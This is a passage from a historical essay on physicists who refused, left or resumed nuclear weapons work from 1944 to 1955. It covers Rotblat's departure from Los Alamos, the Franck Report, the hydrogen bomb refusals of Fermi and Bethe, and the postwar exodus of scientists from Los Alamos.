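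Rotblat's colleagues gave him a farewell party, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He had packed his research notes and correspondence in a box, which Chadwick helped him put on the train from Washington to New York. When he reached New York a few hours later, the box was missing, and by his account nobody ever found it.

### How well the story holds up

Rotblat published this account forty years after he left. The historian Barton Bernstein questioned his memory of what Groves had said, and Rotblat's versions do vary. In 1985 he reported Groves as saying that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, but warned that he could not vouch for the exact words. In his 1989 version, Groves called this only one purpose.

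Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, checked some of the circumstances in a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Groves visited Los Alamos twice in March 1944, so the dinner could have happened when Rotblat said it did. However, Groves's appointment book places Rotblat in Groves's Washington office on February 25, before Rotblat went to New Mexico, whereas Rotblat remembered arriving in January. Groves's 1954 testimony makes the remark more believable. He said under oath that from about two weeks after he took charge he had no illusion "but that Russia was our enemy".

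Brown has suggested that Groves may have made the remark to test Rotblat's loyalty. This would make some sense, since Rotblat was a Pole who had refused British citizenship. Bernstein replied that the idea "cannot be dismissed", but he was not prepared to endorse it.

The argument over the remark matters less than it seems, because Rotblat stayed for about eight months after hearing it, a delay Norris pointed out. In a 1998 interview, which another reader quoted below the same article, Rotblat explained that he had stayed because he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. He also told a writer for The New York Review of Books that the remark had shocked him, but that the news about Germany was what finally caused him to leave.

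The date of that news is also uncertain. Alsos, the American mission that investigated the German project, found its decisive evidence in Strasbourg late in 1944, and Norris thinks Groves was convinced only around the end of November. Sherwin was surprised to hear that anyone at Los Alamos knew in October. Rotblat insisted it was October and thought Chadwick must have seen earlier intelligence, which is possible. If Rotblat heard the news some weeks later than he remembered, he also acted on it more quickly than he remembered.

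Rotblat's worry about Tola was real, even though it served as a cover story. Her last letter to him was from December 1939. He was desperate for news, and Liverpool was a better place than New Mexico to look for her. Wellerstein quotes Rotblat's caveat that he had left "all extraneous personal elements" out of his account, but that this did not make them unimportant. Few readers seem to have paid much attention to the caveat.

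A more serious challenge is Brown's argument, reported by Wellerstein in 2012, that Rotblat was in effect pushed out. Groves had reluctantly let some French scientists join the work in Canada. Their wish to visit Paris and see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known communist, caused a row between Washington and London. This gave Chadwick a reason to remove non-British members from his team. If this was the main cause, Rotblat came closer to being dismissed than to quitting. But Wellerstein adds that the French problem surfaced in December 1944, which is probably too late to explain why Rotblat asked to leave. It might explain why Chadwick helped him leave, although he disagreed with Rotblat's reasons.

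Chadwick had another motive. He wanted Rotblat to revive the physics department in Liverpool, and wrote that Rotblat had "a wider experience on the cyclotron", a type of particle accelerator, "than anyone now in England". In 2025 Brown described the circumstances as "far more complicated" than the essay suggests "but no less noble".

The lost box is the weakest part of the story. Rotblat said he lost all his documents, but many of his personal papers from Los Alamos are now in the Churchill Archives Centre in Cambridge. He may have recovered part of the box's contents or exaggerated the loss. Some people suspect that de Silva took the box.

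On balance, the evidence supports his main claim. He had agonized over the work since 1939, he had joined to deter Germany, and he left within weeks or months of hearing that there was no German bomb to deter. His family worries and Chadwick's plans made it easier for him to go, but they do not explain why he asked to leave when he did.

### Liverpool, medical physics and Pugwash

Rotblat continued to work in nuclear physics after he left Los Alamos. Chadwick wanted him to collate the data that British scientists were bringing back from the Manhattan Project, and Rotblat later taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's own atomic program. In March 1945 he learned in a letter from his brother-in-law that the Nazis had murdered Tola at the Belzec extermination camp. Several other relatives had survived, and he finally applied for British citizenship so that he could help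 them leave Poland.

After the bombing of Hiroshima, Rotblat resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons and to find a branch of physics that would directly benefit people. The change of career took almost five years, during which he helped to plan a large new accelerator at Liverpool. In 1949 he applied for the chair of physics at the medical college of St Bartholomew's Hospital in London. Opponents there complained that he was overqualified and would use up too much research money. Chadwick tried to keep him in nuclear physics, warning that he was close to election to the Royal Society but would never get in if he took the job. Rotblat was 86 when the society elected him.

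At the hospital he studied how radiation affects living tissue. With the physician Patricia Lindop he ran a long experiment on aging in a colony of 30,000 mice. This work helped him as a campaigner. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust. He deduced from the dust's composition that most of the explosive energy had come from fission, and that the fallout was therefore far worse than officials had admitted.

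The philosopher Bertrand Russell learned of these findings and became increasingly alarmed. In 1955 he issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war that called for a conference of scientists. Eleven people signed it, including Albert Einstein, Max Born and Rotblat. According to Rotblat's 2001 Physics Today article, *The Early Days of Pugwash*, twenty-two scientists from ten countries on both sides of the Cold War met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. They had expected a single meeting that might well end in disagreement, but they founded a permanent organization, the Pugwash Conferences. Rotblat was its secretary-general until 1973 and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with it.

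The American authorities remained interested in Rotblat after the war. In 1950 the FBI found his Santa Fe friend in California, where she denied the story about the communist cell. Rotblat had left the check to pay for goods that were unavailable in Britain, and nobody had ever cashed it.

### Whether he was the only one

Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, wrongly calls Rotblat "the only scientist who left Los Alamos". Condon and Bloch had left the year before. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, claims more narrowly that Rotblat alone left the American and British project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed in building a bomb. He may be right, but it is almost impossible to check. De Silva made Rotblat hide his reason, which apparently did not become public until 1985. If anyone else agreed to hide a moral objection and never wrote about it, the files would show only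 a cover reason, such as family troubles.

Even if there were a few such scientists, they would be a tiny proportion of the staff. Three known departures would amount to 3% of the 100 physicists originally planned for Los Alamos, and the laboratory exceeded that number within months. The Manhattan Project as a whole employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak, most of them unaware of its purpose.

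None of the three departures clearly slowed the bomb. Condon left while the laboratory was still organizing itself, which may have made Oppenheimer somewhat less efficient. Bloch had finished his main task before he left. Rotblat had been measuring the gamma rays that fission gives off. The hardest remaining problem was making the implosion symmetrical, which by his own account was not his field. The first test took place less than seven months after he sailed.

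### Why the others stayed

Many scientists at Los Alamos had joined for the same reason as Rotblat, and he wondered for the rest of his life why they did not leave too. Once he had asked to leave, he was not allowed to discuss it with them, so he relied on earlier conversations and much later ones to understand their reasons.

The reason Rotblat heard most often for staying was scientific curiosity. People wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and felt that the debate over using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others were willing to put the debate off until the war ended, because they believed the bomb would save many American lives by defeating Japan quickly. Some agreed that the work should have stopped when the German threat did, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists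 had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

In 2001 he also mentioned inertia, since people who had gone so far were eager to see the result. Richard Feynman offers some support for this. Shortly before his death, Feynman told the BBC that in the rush to finish he forgot to think about why he had joined, as Byers recounts in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (2002).

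These explanations are plausible, but Rotblat gave no numbers, and having left, he was not a neutral judge of those who stayed. He also omitted ignorance about Germany as a reason for staying. Chadwick saw high-level intelligence and shared it with him, whereas Groves, according to Norris, tried to limit news about Germany to keep the scientists working. Ignorance may explain much of why they stayed in the winter of 1944, but it cannot explain why work continued at full speed after Germany surrendered in May 1945, when everybody knew that the original danger had gone.

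Rotblat could also leave more easily than most. He answered to Chadwick, not Oppenheimer, and he had a laboratory waiting for him in Liverpool, where Chadwick wanted him. A young American physicist who depended on Oppenheimer for a reference had more to lose, and the soldiers on the technical staff could not resign. Rotblat did not claim to be morally better than his colleagues. He wrote in 1985 that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would behave differently in a similar situation.

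### Protest from inside the project

The strongest organized dissent came from scientists who stayed. The University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, which had done much of the project's early reactor work, had solved its main problems by 1945, so its staff had time to think about the future. Younger scientists held seminars on the subject, although the Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes.

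On June 11, 1945, a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck completed the Franck Report, which advised against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. The report argued that the United States would lose public support around the world, and that such an attack would start an arms race and make it harder to reach an agreement on international control. It proposed that the government first demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area. Compton sent the report to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, with a covering memo that played down its importance. A panel of four senior scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, answered within days that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

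Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had served on Franck's committee, then organized a petition. He wanted many of the project's scientists to go "clearly and unmistakably on record" as morally opposed to using the bombs at that stage of the war. The government ignored the petition as well.

Staying gave Franck's group a way to reach Stimson that Rotblat, sworn to silence, did not have, but it did not change the decision. Staying was not necessarily safer, either. On July 4, 1945, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, a scientific adviser to the British government, asking what Szilard had told him at a 1943 meeting. According to *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*, if Szilard had revealed anything secret, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act.

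## The refusal to work on the hydrogen bomb and how it ended, 1949 to 1952

The protests of 1945 came when the atomic bomb was nearly finished, but the argument over the hydrogen bomb began before anyone knew how to make one. Several of the physicists the government most wanted refused to help. No other American weapon is a clearer example of leading scientists refusing as a group. But the two most important of those who refused, Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, were both working on the hydrogen bomb within a year.

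A hydrogen bomb gets its energy from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, and needs an atomic bomb to set it off. Physicists in 1949 called the proposed weapon the Super and expected it to be about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Edward Teller had been promoting the idea since 1942. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history based largely on letters, diaries and government files, none of the scientists at Los Alamos raised a moral objection to it during the war. By the summer of 1949 even Teller had little hope of a serious effort to build it. Then in September an American plane over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris, which showed that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

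### The advice of October 1949

Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), responded by calling for an effort comparable in talent and money to the one that produced the first atomic bomb. Ernest Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez went to Washington to lobby for it. The AEC asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of outside scientists and engineers under Oppenheimer, whether to go ahead. Eight of the nine members met from October 28 to 30, among them Fermi, Rabi and James Conant, the president of Harvard.

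All eight advised against it. They doubted the design and were not sure that the Super would do more damage for the money than ordinary atomic bombs, but they put the chance of developing it within five years at better than even. Their main objection was that nobody could use such a bomb on military targets alone. Six members, led by Conant, wanted the United States to renounce it completely, and warned that it "might become a weapon of genocide".

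Fermi and Rabi wrote a separate opinion. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", moral language at least as strong as the majority's, but their proposal was less absolute. They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to develop the weapon, and thought it could rely on detecting a test if a country broke the pledge. As Galison and Bernstein point out, this implied that America would need the bomb if the Soviet Union built one.

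The AEC had asked the committee for an opinion, not a design, so this advice was not a refusal to work on the bomb. But according to the diary of the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, Rabi told the meeting that the government would go ahead anyway and that the "only question is who will be willing to join in it".

The committee's conviction was also fairly new, as it had supported slow work on the Super since 1947. On October 21 Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, and nine days later he helped write the majority opinion against developing it. He later attributed the change to Conant's firmness. Members who had reached a position so quickly, under the influence of one strong personality, might be expected to abandon it when circumstances changed.

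### Truman's decision and the appeal of the twelve physicists

The AEC's commissioners voted three to two against the Super. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted it and argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have such a weapon if the United States did not. President Truman referred the question to a committee of three senior officials. On January 31, 1950, he approved their recommendation in a seven-minute meeting and announced that the AEC would continue its work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. He also barred the release of further official information without his approval.

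Lilienthal took the news to the advisory committee the same afternoon and found the meeting "like a funeral party". Some members asked whether they should resign. He urged them not to, and they stayed, so the program's official scientific advisers were people who had wanted to stop it.

Three days later, at the end of a physics conference in New York, twelve prominent physicists, including Bethe and his friend Victor Weisskopf, issued a public appeal. They called the hydrogen bomb a means of exterminating whole populations and asked the United States to pledge never to use it first. They did not propose that physicists boycott the work.

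That spring, Bethe (1950) set out the reasoning at length in *The Hydrogen Bomb*. He argued that the conflict with the Soviet Union was mainly about means. Americans could accept the declared Soviet aim of a decent living for everyone, but not the labor camps, the spying on friends and the suppression of free speech. If the United States won by mass slaughter, people would remember how it had won rather than what it had fought for. He also thought the bomb would weaken the country militarily once both sides had it, because America had more big cities than the Soviet Union and many were near the sea.

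Bethe then considered what would happen if the Soviet Union got the hydrogen bomb first. He thought ordinary atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation, but he accepted that the United States might build hydrogen bombs to deter the Soviet Union from using its own, which he called the only valid reason. This concession meant that his opposition depended partly on whether anyone could build a hydrogen bomb, and in April 1950 nobody knew.

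### The recruiting drive

Teller had started recruiting in the autumn of 1949, with the permission of Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos. He asked Fermi first. In an interview recorded by Web of Stories, Teller recalled that Fermi said he hoped the bomb would not work and that everybody, including the Soviets, would be happier if it did not, then added, "and I will not work on it". Teller thought this was unusually strong language for Fermi. Teller, whom Fermi had turned down, was recalling the conversation long afterwards, but he had no obvious motive to invent the words, and they are consistent with the opinion Fermi signed that October.

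Teller asked Bethe next and remembered him saying yes. Bethe's account, written in 1954 and published as *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (1989), mentions only "the greatest misgivings". Teller's memory seems fairly good, because Oppenheimer wrote on October 21 that Bethe was seriously considering a full-time return to Los Alamos. Bethe then had a long talk with Weisskopf about what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like. They agreed that even if America won, the world would no longer be one they wanted to preserve. He had a similar conversation with George Placzek, who had helped try to recruit Rasetti for Montreal during the war. The three men were so worked up that Weisskopf and Placzek went home in each other's coats and Bethe missed his plane. By October 31 Bethe had decided to stay out, and he wrote to Weisskopf that day that he felt very much better.

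After Truman's announcement Teller tried again, this time in print. He wrote that physicists had been "on a honeymoon with mesons", the short-lived particles many of them were studying, and that the holiday was over. He argued that the scientist's job was to find out how nature works, and that the American people and their representatives should decide whether to build or use a hydrogen bomb.

On February 14, 1950, Bethe wrote to Bradbury that developing the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security", and that he would take no part in any discussion of it. Few refusals have left such good evidence of motive, because Bethe was writing privately, at the time, to the man who wanted to hire him. He added that he might change his mind if war broke out, and four months later North Korea invaded the South.

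Bradbury's letters from the end of March describe the rest of the search. Julian Schwinger, a leading theorist at Harvard, "won't come as things stand now", but Bradbury thought he might if Conant told him that it would be appropriate. Richard Feynman was "pretty definitely 'no'", though Bradbury thought somebody should try to get him. Another theorist, Herman Feshbach, was doubtful. Galison and Bernstein give no reason for Schwinger's refusal or for Feynman's. The two may have shared Bethe's objections, or they may simply have preferred their own research. If Bradbury was right that Conant could have persuaded Schwinger, then Schwinger's refusal was not absolute, but Bradbury may have been too optimistic, as recruiters often are.

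On March 27 Bradbury complained to General James McCormack, an AEC official, about the "absence of enthusiasm in men like Oppie, Bethe, Weisskopf" and the physicists they influenced. He noted that Oppenheimer had so far been "neutral" and asked whether anyone could persuade him to be more than that. Los Alamos wanted four young theorists from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Oppenheimer worked, and Bradbury hoped Oppenheimer would help interview them. Bradbury thought members of the advisory committee had accepted a duty not to be neutral about the AEC's programs, whatever their personal feelings. Teller made much the same complaint to a congressional aide in April.

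Oppenheimer's enemies later accused him of persuading other scientists not to work on the hydrogen bomb. At the 1954 hearing that ended with Oppenheimer losing his clearance, Bethe testified that after Truman's decision Oppenheimer "would never discuss any matters of policy with me" (Bethe, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). But on the day he turned Bradbury down, Bethe had written to Weisskopf about a long talk with Oppenheimer, who "agreed very much with what we had done" and stressed the need to keep the issue alive. The letter is more reliable than testimony that Bethe gave four years later in defense of a friend. It suggests that Oppenheimer privately encouraged the public campaign, but it does not show that he told anyone to refuse a job.

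Bradbury also attributed the shortage to universities and laboratories that did not want to release their best physicists, and to secrecy. He told McCormack that the strongest thing the government could do was to let scientists know the real state of the project, which then needed scientific ideas more than engineering. A theorist who knew only what was in the newspapers could easily think that the interesting part was over. Bradbury guessed that telling scientists this would reveal little that Stalin did not already know or suspect.

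### Moving the work to Princeton

John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist, reluctantly agreed to join the project. He was on sabbatical in Europe when the AEC asked him, and he put off answering. While staying with Niels Bohr in Copenhagen, he mentioned his doubts at breakfast. After Bohr asked whether he imagined for one moment that Europe would be free of Soviet control without the bomb, Wheeler went to Los Alamos.

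After about eight months there, Wheeler was frustrated at how few theorists had followed him. He wrote to Lawrence that since the men would not come to the work, he had "decided to take the work to the men". With an AEC contract, he set up a group at Princeton to calculate whether particular bomb designs would work. It was called Project Matterhorn B, with the B standing for bomb, and moved into its quarters in May 1951. The mathematician John von Neumann and the astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer took part. Wheeler had told his department chairman that Princeton's new computer would be indispensable, and that if graduate students were going to do some of their training on military projects, this was a good one for them. Oppenheimer supported the plan, which does not fit well with the claim that he was sabotaging the program.

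Wheeler most wanted Feynman, who had been his student before the war. In March 1951 he wrote to Feynman that he put the chance of war by September at 40 percent or more. Feynman planned to spend the next year in Brazil, but Wheeler asked whether he would consider working at Princeton until at least September 1952 if the emergency became acute. Wheeler had no patience with nuclear physicists who thought they should leave their subject in wartime to advise generals on tactics. He wrote that such advice might improve results by a factor of two, while factors of five and twenty were at stake in weapon design. He told Feynman that he would make more difference at Princeton than anywhere else in the country.

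Feynman declined to work on the hydrogen bomb. In the previous war, he had changed his mind within a few minutes because a dangerous enemy might build the bomb first. The same kind of argument didn't persuade him this time, and we don't know whether he objected to the weapon or just wanted to go to Brazil.

Matterhorn helps to separate reluctance to live at Los Alamos from reluctance to work on the bomb. A physicist who mainly disliked the idea of living behind a fence in New Mexico could now work on the bomb from a university town. Rabi, who had turned down a full-time post at Los Alamos in 1943, consulted for the Princeton group despite having called the weapon evil in 1949. But the new location did not solve the recruiting problem, so isolation cannot fully explain it. The group nevertheless finished some of the main calculations for the first test by the spring of 1952.

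### How the refusals ended

The exposure of Klaus Fuchs, the physicist whom Max Born had advised to stay out of the wartime project, was the first event that might have changed the refusers' minds. On February 3, 1950, the public learned that Fuchs had been a Soviet spy. He had attended a secret conference on the Super in 1946, and newspapers announced that he had given away the hydrogen bomb. Strauss planned to show Bethe parts of Fuchs's confession, expecting this to straighten Bethe out and have a good effect on other physicists.

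The case did not persuade Bethe, who wrote his refusal to Bradbury eleven days after the story broke. Galison and Bernstein find that it did not alter the views of Oppenheimer or Conant either. It had more effect on the government, and on March 10 Truman secretly ordered preparations for producing the bomb before scientists had established whether they could make one.

The Korean War, which began in late June 1950, had a much greater effect on the physicists. Truman committed American ground troops on June 30, and that summer Bethe and other holdouts agreed to consult on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe had told Bradbury that war might change his decision, so he was not breaking his word. Four years later, however, he testified that he had started work mostly in the hope of proving a hydrogen bomb impossible, because conclusive proof would have protected the United States better than the weapon could.

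That is a strange motive for joining a weapons program, and it conveniently spared him from saying he had changed his mind about the morality of the weapon. But it was an unwise thing to tell a security board, which makes it easier to believe. The hope was also reasonable at the time.

Fermi went to Los Alamos that summer too. He and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam calculated whether the Super's fuel would keep burning once lit, and found that it probably would not. Fermi had told Teller that he hoped the bomb would fail, and for several months his own work supported that hope. He and Bethe were taking part only conditionally, and neither had joined the permanent staff.

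The hope ended in the spring of 1951, after Teller and Ulam issued a secret report on March 9. Earlier designs had relied on the heat of an atomic bomb to ignite the hydrogen fuel. Teller and Ulam proposed using the bomb's energy to squeeze the fuel as well, which would make it burn far more efficiently.

Within a month Teller had worked out a new type of bomb on paper. In June Oppenheimer hosted a meeting in Princeton where Bethe, Fermi, Wheeler, the AEC and most of its advisers discussed the idea and all agreed to pursue it quickly. Oppenheimer later called the idea "technically sweet", and said that when scientists see something like that, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only afterwards.

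Bethe gave a different reason, which was that the United States should have hydrogen bombs first once they were very likely possible. This follows from the one argument for the bomb that he had accepted in a 1950 article, though not from his claim there that atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. He never became enthusiastic, and in his 1954 account he still maintained that America's position would have been tolerable even if only the Soviet Union had the weapon, and that the best outcome would have been for neither country to develop it.

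At his hearing, Oppenheimer went further and claimed that the committee would never have opposed the project if this had been the technical proposal in 1949. That is hard to reconcile with the report, in which the majority urged the country to renounce a weapon they thought would probably work. With his clearance at stake, he had good reason to play down the moral objection. But he may also have been partly right about himself and his colleagues, because a clumsy and expensive project is easier to condemn than an elegant one, and few people can say exactly how much of their disapproval was moral.

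Galison and Bernstein do not mention Schwinger or Feynman changing their minds. Conant, whom nobody had asked to design anything, remained opposed to the hydrogen bomb. He and Oppenheimer left the advisory committee in June 1952, after Truman chose not to reappoint them. Conant wrote in his diary that he was through with "a bad business now threatening to become really bad".

### Whether refusal delayed the bomb

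Teller was sure the program had lacked people and support. In the autumn of 1950, as calculations cast doubt on his design, he told the advisory committee that Los Alamos lacked staff for calculation and for bold thinking. In 1952 he wrote that progress had been much too slow for seven years. In 1954 he testified that if Oppenheimer had given the project his moral support in 1945, the country could have had the bomb about four years earlier. Strauss also blamed the small staff and the project's unpopularity with some physicists.

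He was right that the numbers had been small. The Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, which did the basic work on weapon design, shrank from more than thirty scientists during the war to eight in 1946. By Teller's count, the senior physicists who worked on the Super between 1947 and 1949 spent a combined eleven months on it. But the scientists who left Los Alamos had not done so to protest the hydrogen bomb. Bethe explains that most wanted to return to teaching and open research, and that students were crowding into physics courses after the war. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a dissertation chapter on the laboratory's early years, shows that the shortage also hurt work on ordinary atomic bombs and delayed a series of tests from 1947 to 1948.

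The refusals of 1950 kept some of the country's most gifted theorists away from Los Alamos, but the laboratory's Theoretical Division still grew from 22 scientists to 35 that year. Most people at Los Alamos wanted to build the bomb. When Bethe visited around April 1 and tried to defend the advisory committee's view, he met with "almost universal hostility".

A more serious problem was that the design was wrong. The best evidence is *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (Bethe, 1952), a secret history that Bethe wrote for the AEC that May, partly to answer the charge of slowness. According to Bethe, the laboratory resumed the work using assumptions from 1946. Ulam and one assistant then found that the bomb would need far more tritium than Teller had estimated. The AEC had to make tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, in reactors, which meant making less plutonium for atomic bombs.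 In November 1950 the AEC's new chairman, Gordon Dean, warned Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up a hundred or more ordinary ones. Fermi and Ulam's calculation made the prospects even worse. By the end of the year, Bethe wrote, every important point of the 1946 program had turned out to be wrong.

On this account, extra staff in 1950 would mostly have spent their time on a bomb that could not work. The program lacked an idea, and Bethe thought that harder work would probably not have produced it sooner. It came from a series of accidents. Ulam, for instance, thought of his part of it while trying to improve ordinary atomic bombs. In his testimony, Bethe said that the discovery, like relativity, could not have been planned, though he was not comparing their importance.

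Bethe had a stake in the dispute. He had refused to join the project in 1950, he was Oppenheimer's friend, and he wrote his history while Teller was campaigning for a second weapons laboratory on the grounds that Los Alamos was too slow. Teller maintained that the new design had grown naturally out of earlier work, so more effort would have produced it sooner. Galison and Bernstein note the irony that Teller's opponents had to insist on his genius to defend the pace of the program, while Teller had to make his own invention sound almost inevitable.

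Someone could have discovered the failure of the old design earlier, which is a better argument that the bomb was delayed than the one Teller made. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), who obtained the secret history through a freedom of information request, report in *The H-Bomb* that Bethe agreed the crucial calculations could have come sooner, because the data already existed. Richard Garwin said that some important measurements, from an experiment he designed, could also have come sooner. Bethe believed that despair over the old design had driven Teller to invent the new one. If so, Teller might have invented it earlier had he known sooner that the old design failed. Even if nobody can plan an inspiration, it is more likely to come when more clever people are thinking about the problem.

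But most of the time lost in this way was lost between 1946 and 1949, when the shortage was due to the end of the war and nobody had yet refused. The refusals can account for much less, because only thirteen months passed between Truman's decision and the report by Teller and Ulam, and Bethe and Fermi were helping for more than half of that time. Neither thought of the solution, though Feynman or Schwinger might have.

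Conceiving the new design earlier might not have produced a bomb equally early, because the design also needed better atomic bombs and much faster computers. Bethe points out that both became available only between about 1950 and 1952. The refusals of 1950 probably delayed the program by a few months at most, and perhaps not at all.

### The first test

Teller, the hydrogen bomb's greatest advocate, left Los Alamos in the autumn of 1951, soon after serious work on the new design began. The laboratory proposed a full test in November 1952, but he wanted it four to six months earlier. He also distrusted the people in charge, although colleagues had urged him to direct the theoretical work himself. Bethe, the most prominent scientist to have refused to work on the bomb, was back at Los Alamos that winter, helping to finish it. In March 1952 the theorists found a problem that required a major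 redesign, and they solved it just in time for the November date. Bethe concluded that a test on Teller's schedule would very probably have failed.

A few scientists made a last attempt to stop the weapon. In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, advised the government to postpone the test. The panel argued that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could develop a hydrogen bomb without testing, so there might still be time to agree to ban such tests. The proposal found no support in Washington. Truman would have liked a short delay to keep the subject out of the presidential election, but AEC advisers told him even that would be too wasteful.

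The United States exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device on November 1, 1952, at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific. It was the size of a house and far too heavy to use as a weapon. A version that a plane could carry followed in March 1954.

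## What happened to American physicists who gave up or lost weapons work, 1945 to 1955

Most of the physicists who argued over the hydrogen bomb in 1950 had already left weapons work once, in the months after Japan surrendered. Hardly any of them suffered for leaving, because universities badly needed physicists and the government still wanted their advice. Other scientists of the same generation lost clearances, jobs or passports, usually because officials suspected their politics. Some ended up abroad, including one who led missile work in China.

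### The exodus from Los Alamos

Los Alamos had 3,000 staff at its wartime peak. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* gives about 1,000 by October 1945, though that may include only civilians, since many of the soldiers on the technical staff were still waiting for their discharge that winter. The eight men who had led the laboratory's seven technical divisions, including Bethe, Fermi, Bacher and Robert Wilson, all left between November 1, 1945, and February 8, 1946. The dates come from *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961), an official account written in 1946 and 1947.

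Most people had ordinary reasons to leave, such as wanting to return to teaching or open research. About 1,600 of the staff were young scientists and technicians in uniform, and nearly all wanted to be civilians again. Nobody knew whether Congress would keep the laboratory open. In February 1946 the water pipes froze for weeks, and families had to collect water in buckets from tank trucks.

Conscience also played a part. One group, led by one of the most senior scientists, wanted to abandon the laboratory and leave it as a monument. Truslow and Smith record that a number of senior people left with "strong convictions" about classified work, particularly on atomic weapons, but that a larger number thought the work had to continue and were willing to help to some degree. The laboratory hired many of these people as consultants, and 57 outside visitors attended a six-day technical conference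 in August 1946.

Universities could absorb so many physicists because the war had emptied their departments and made the subject famous. They offered higher salaries than Los Alamos, which could not easily match them until it revised its wartime pay scales in February 1946. The government also paid for much of the new academic research. Total defense spending fell from $81.5 billion in 1945 to $13.1 billion in 1947 (Stever 2002, *In War and Peace*). Nuclear and high-energy physics still received lavish federal support (Schweber 2007, *Defending against nuclear weapons*), much of it from the Navy and the AEC. A physicist could therefore leave a weapons laboratory and publish openly while still living on military money, a better alternative than most people who have quit secret work since have had.

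The exodus from Los Alamos did more to slow American weapons work than any refusal. Truslow and Smith write that technical activity came "practically to a standstill" after the war. Work on atomic bombs languished until the summer of 1946, when the laboratory tested two slightly improved ones at Bikini Atoll (Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Postwar World*). In May 1946, Bradbury announced that from September the laboratory would no longer pay the fares of employees who went home. Undecided employees made up their minds, and the staff stabilized. In a 1954 statement reprinted by Los Alamos Science (1983), Bradbury said that the staff had grown from 1,200 in 1946 to 3,000.

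### Norbert Wiener's letter

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, deliberately made his refusal public. During the war he had developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun. Afterwards, a researcher working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked him for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government. Wiener refused, and The Atlantic Monthly published his reply in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947).

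He wrote that scholars had always given information to anyone who seriously asked for it, but that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so was "not a necessarily innocent act". He thought that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect American ones. He also attacked military secrecy, which he expected to make scientists irresponsible and eventually kill science. He admitted that he was now censoring his own ideas, but said he would not accept "a censorship in which I do not participate".

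The letter did almost nothing to withhold knowledge, because the government owned the paper and Wiener conceded that the company could get it with enough effort. His promise not to publish future work that might help "irresponsible militarists" was more ambitious but hard to keep. In 1948 he published *Cybernetics*, a general theory of control and communication in machines and animals, which weapons engineers could also read.

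Strand recounts in *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* that Wiener also made national news by canceling a talk at a symposium on calculating machines because the military was paying for it. None of this ended his career. He stayed at MIT until he retired in 1960, and received the National Medal of Science shortly before he died in 1964.

### Robert Wilson's accelerators

Robert Wilson, who had broken the secrecy rules to tell Feynman about the bomb, was a pacifist before the war. Early in 1945, when Germany was nearly beaten, he called a meeting at Los Alamos to discuss why the scientists there were still building the bomb. Oppenheimer advised him not to hold it, then came and dominated it, arguing that the nations about to found the United Nations ought to know that such a weapon existed. The twenty or so people present agreed to carry on. Wilson described the meeting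 in 1982, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*.

Robert Wilson said that after the war he returned to his pacifist views and would have "no part to do with any secret projects". Atomic Archive's *Robert Wilson (1914–2000)* states that he refused any work that required a security clearance. Oppenheimer did not think refusing to work on anything was a proper response, and the two men were angry with each other for years.

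Wilson's letters from the early 1950s do not quite support this. Schweber found that in August 1952 Wilson worked out that an accelerator weighing a few tons might protect a city from an atomic bomb by spraying the falling bomb with radiation, making it go off too early and with much less force. He sent the idea to the AEC, Lawrence and Oppenheimer. He told Bethe that he was not enthusiastic, since it might lead to secrecy at his own laboratory, but that he felt "driven to support it" because it could be so important. In October he explained the scheme to an AEC conference in Washington. He also consulted at Los Alamos on shock waves that might help control fusion. Schweber concludes that Wilson kept out of nuclear weapon design after the war but did do some secret work. In later life Wilson mentioned only the medical uses of compact accelerators.

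Robert Wilson had been interested in medicine since 1946, when he published a paper proposing to treat cancer with protons. He later said he had wanted "to salvage what was left of" his conscience. Protons release most of their energy near the end of their path, so a doctor can aim them at a tumor and do less damage to the tissue around it. By 2007 more than 45,000 patients had received the treatment.

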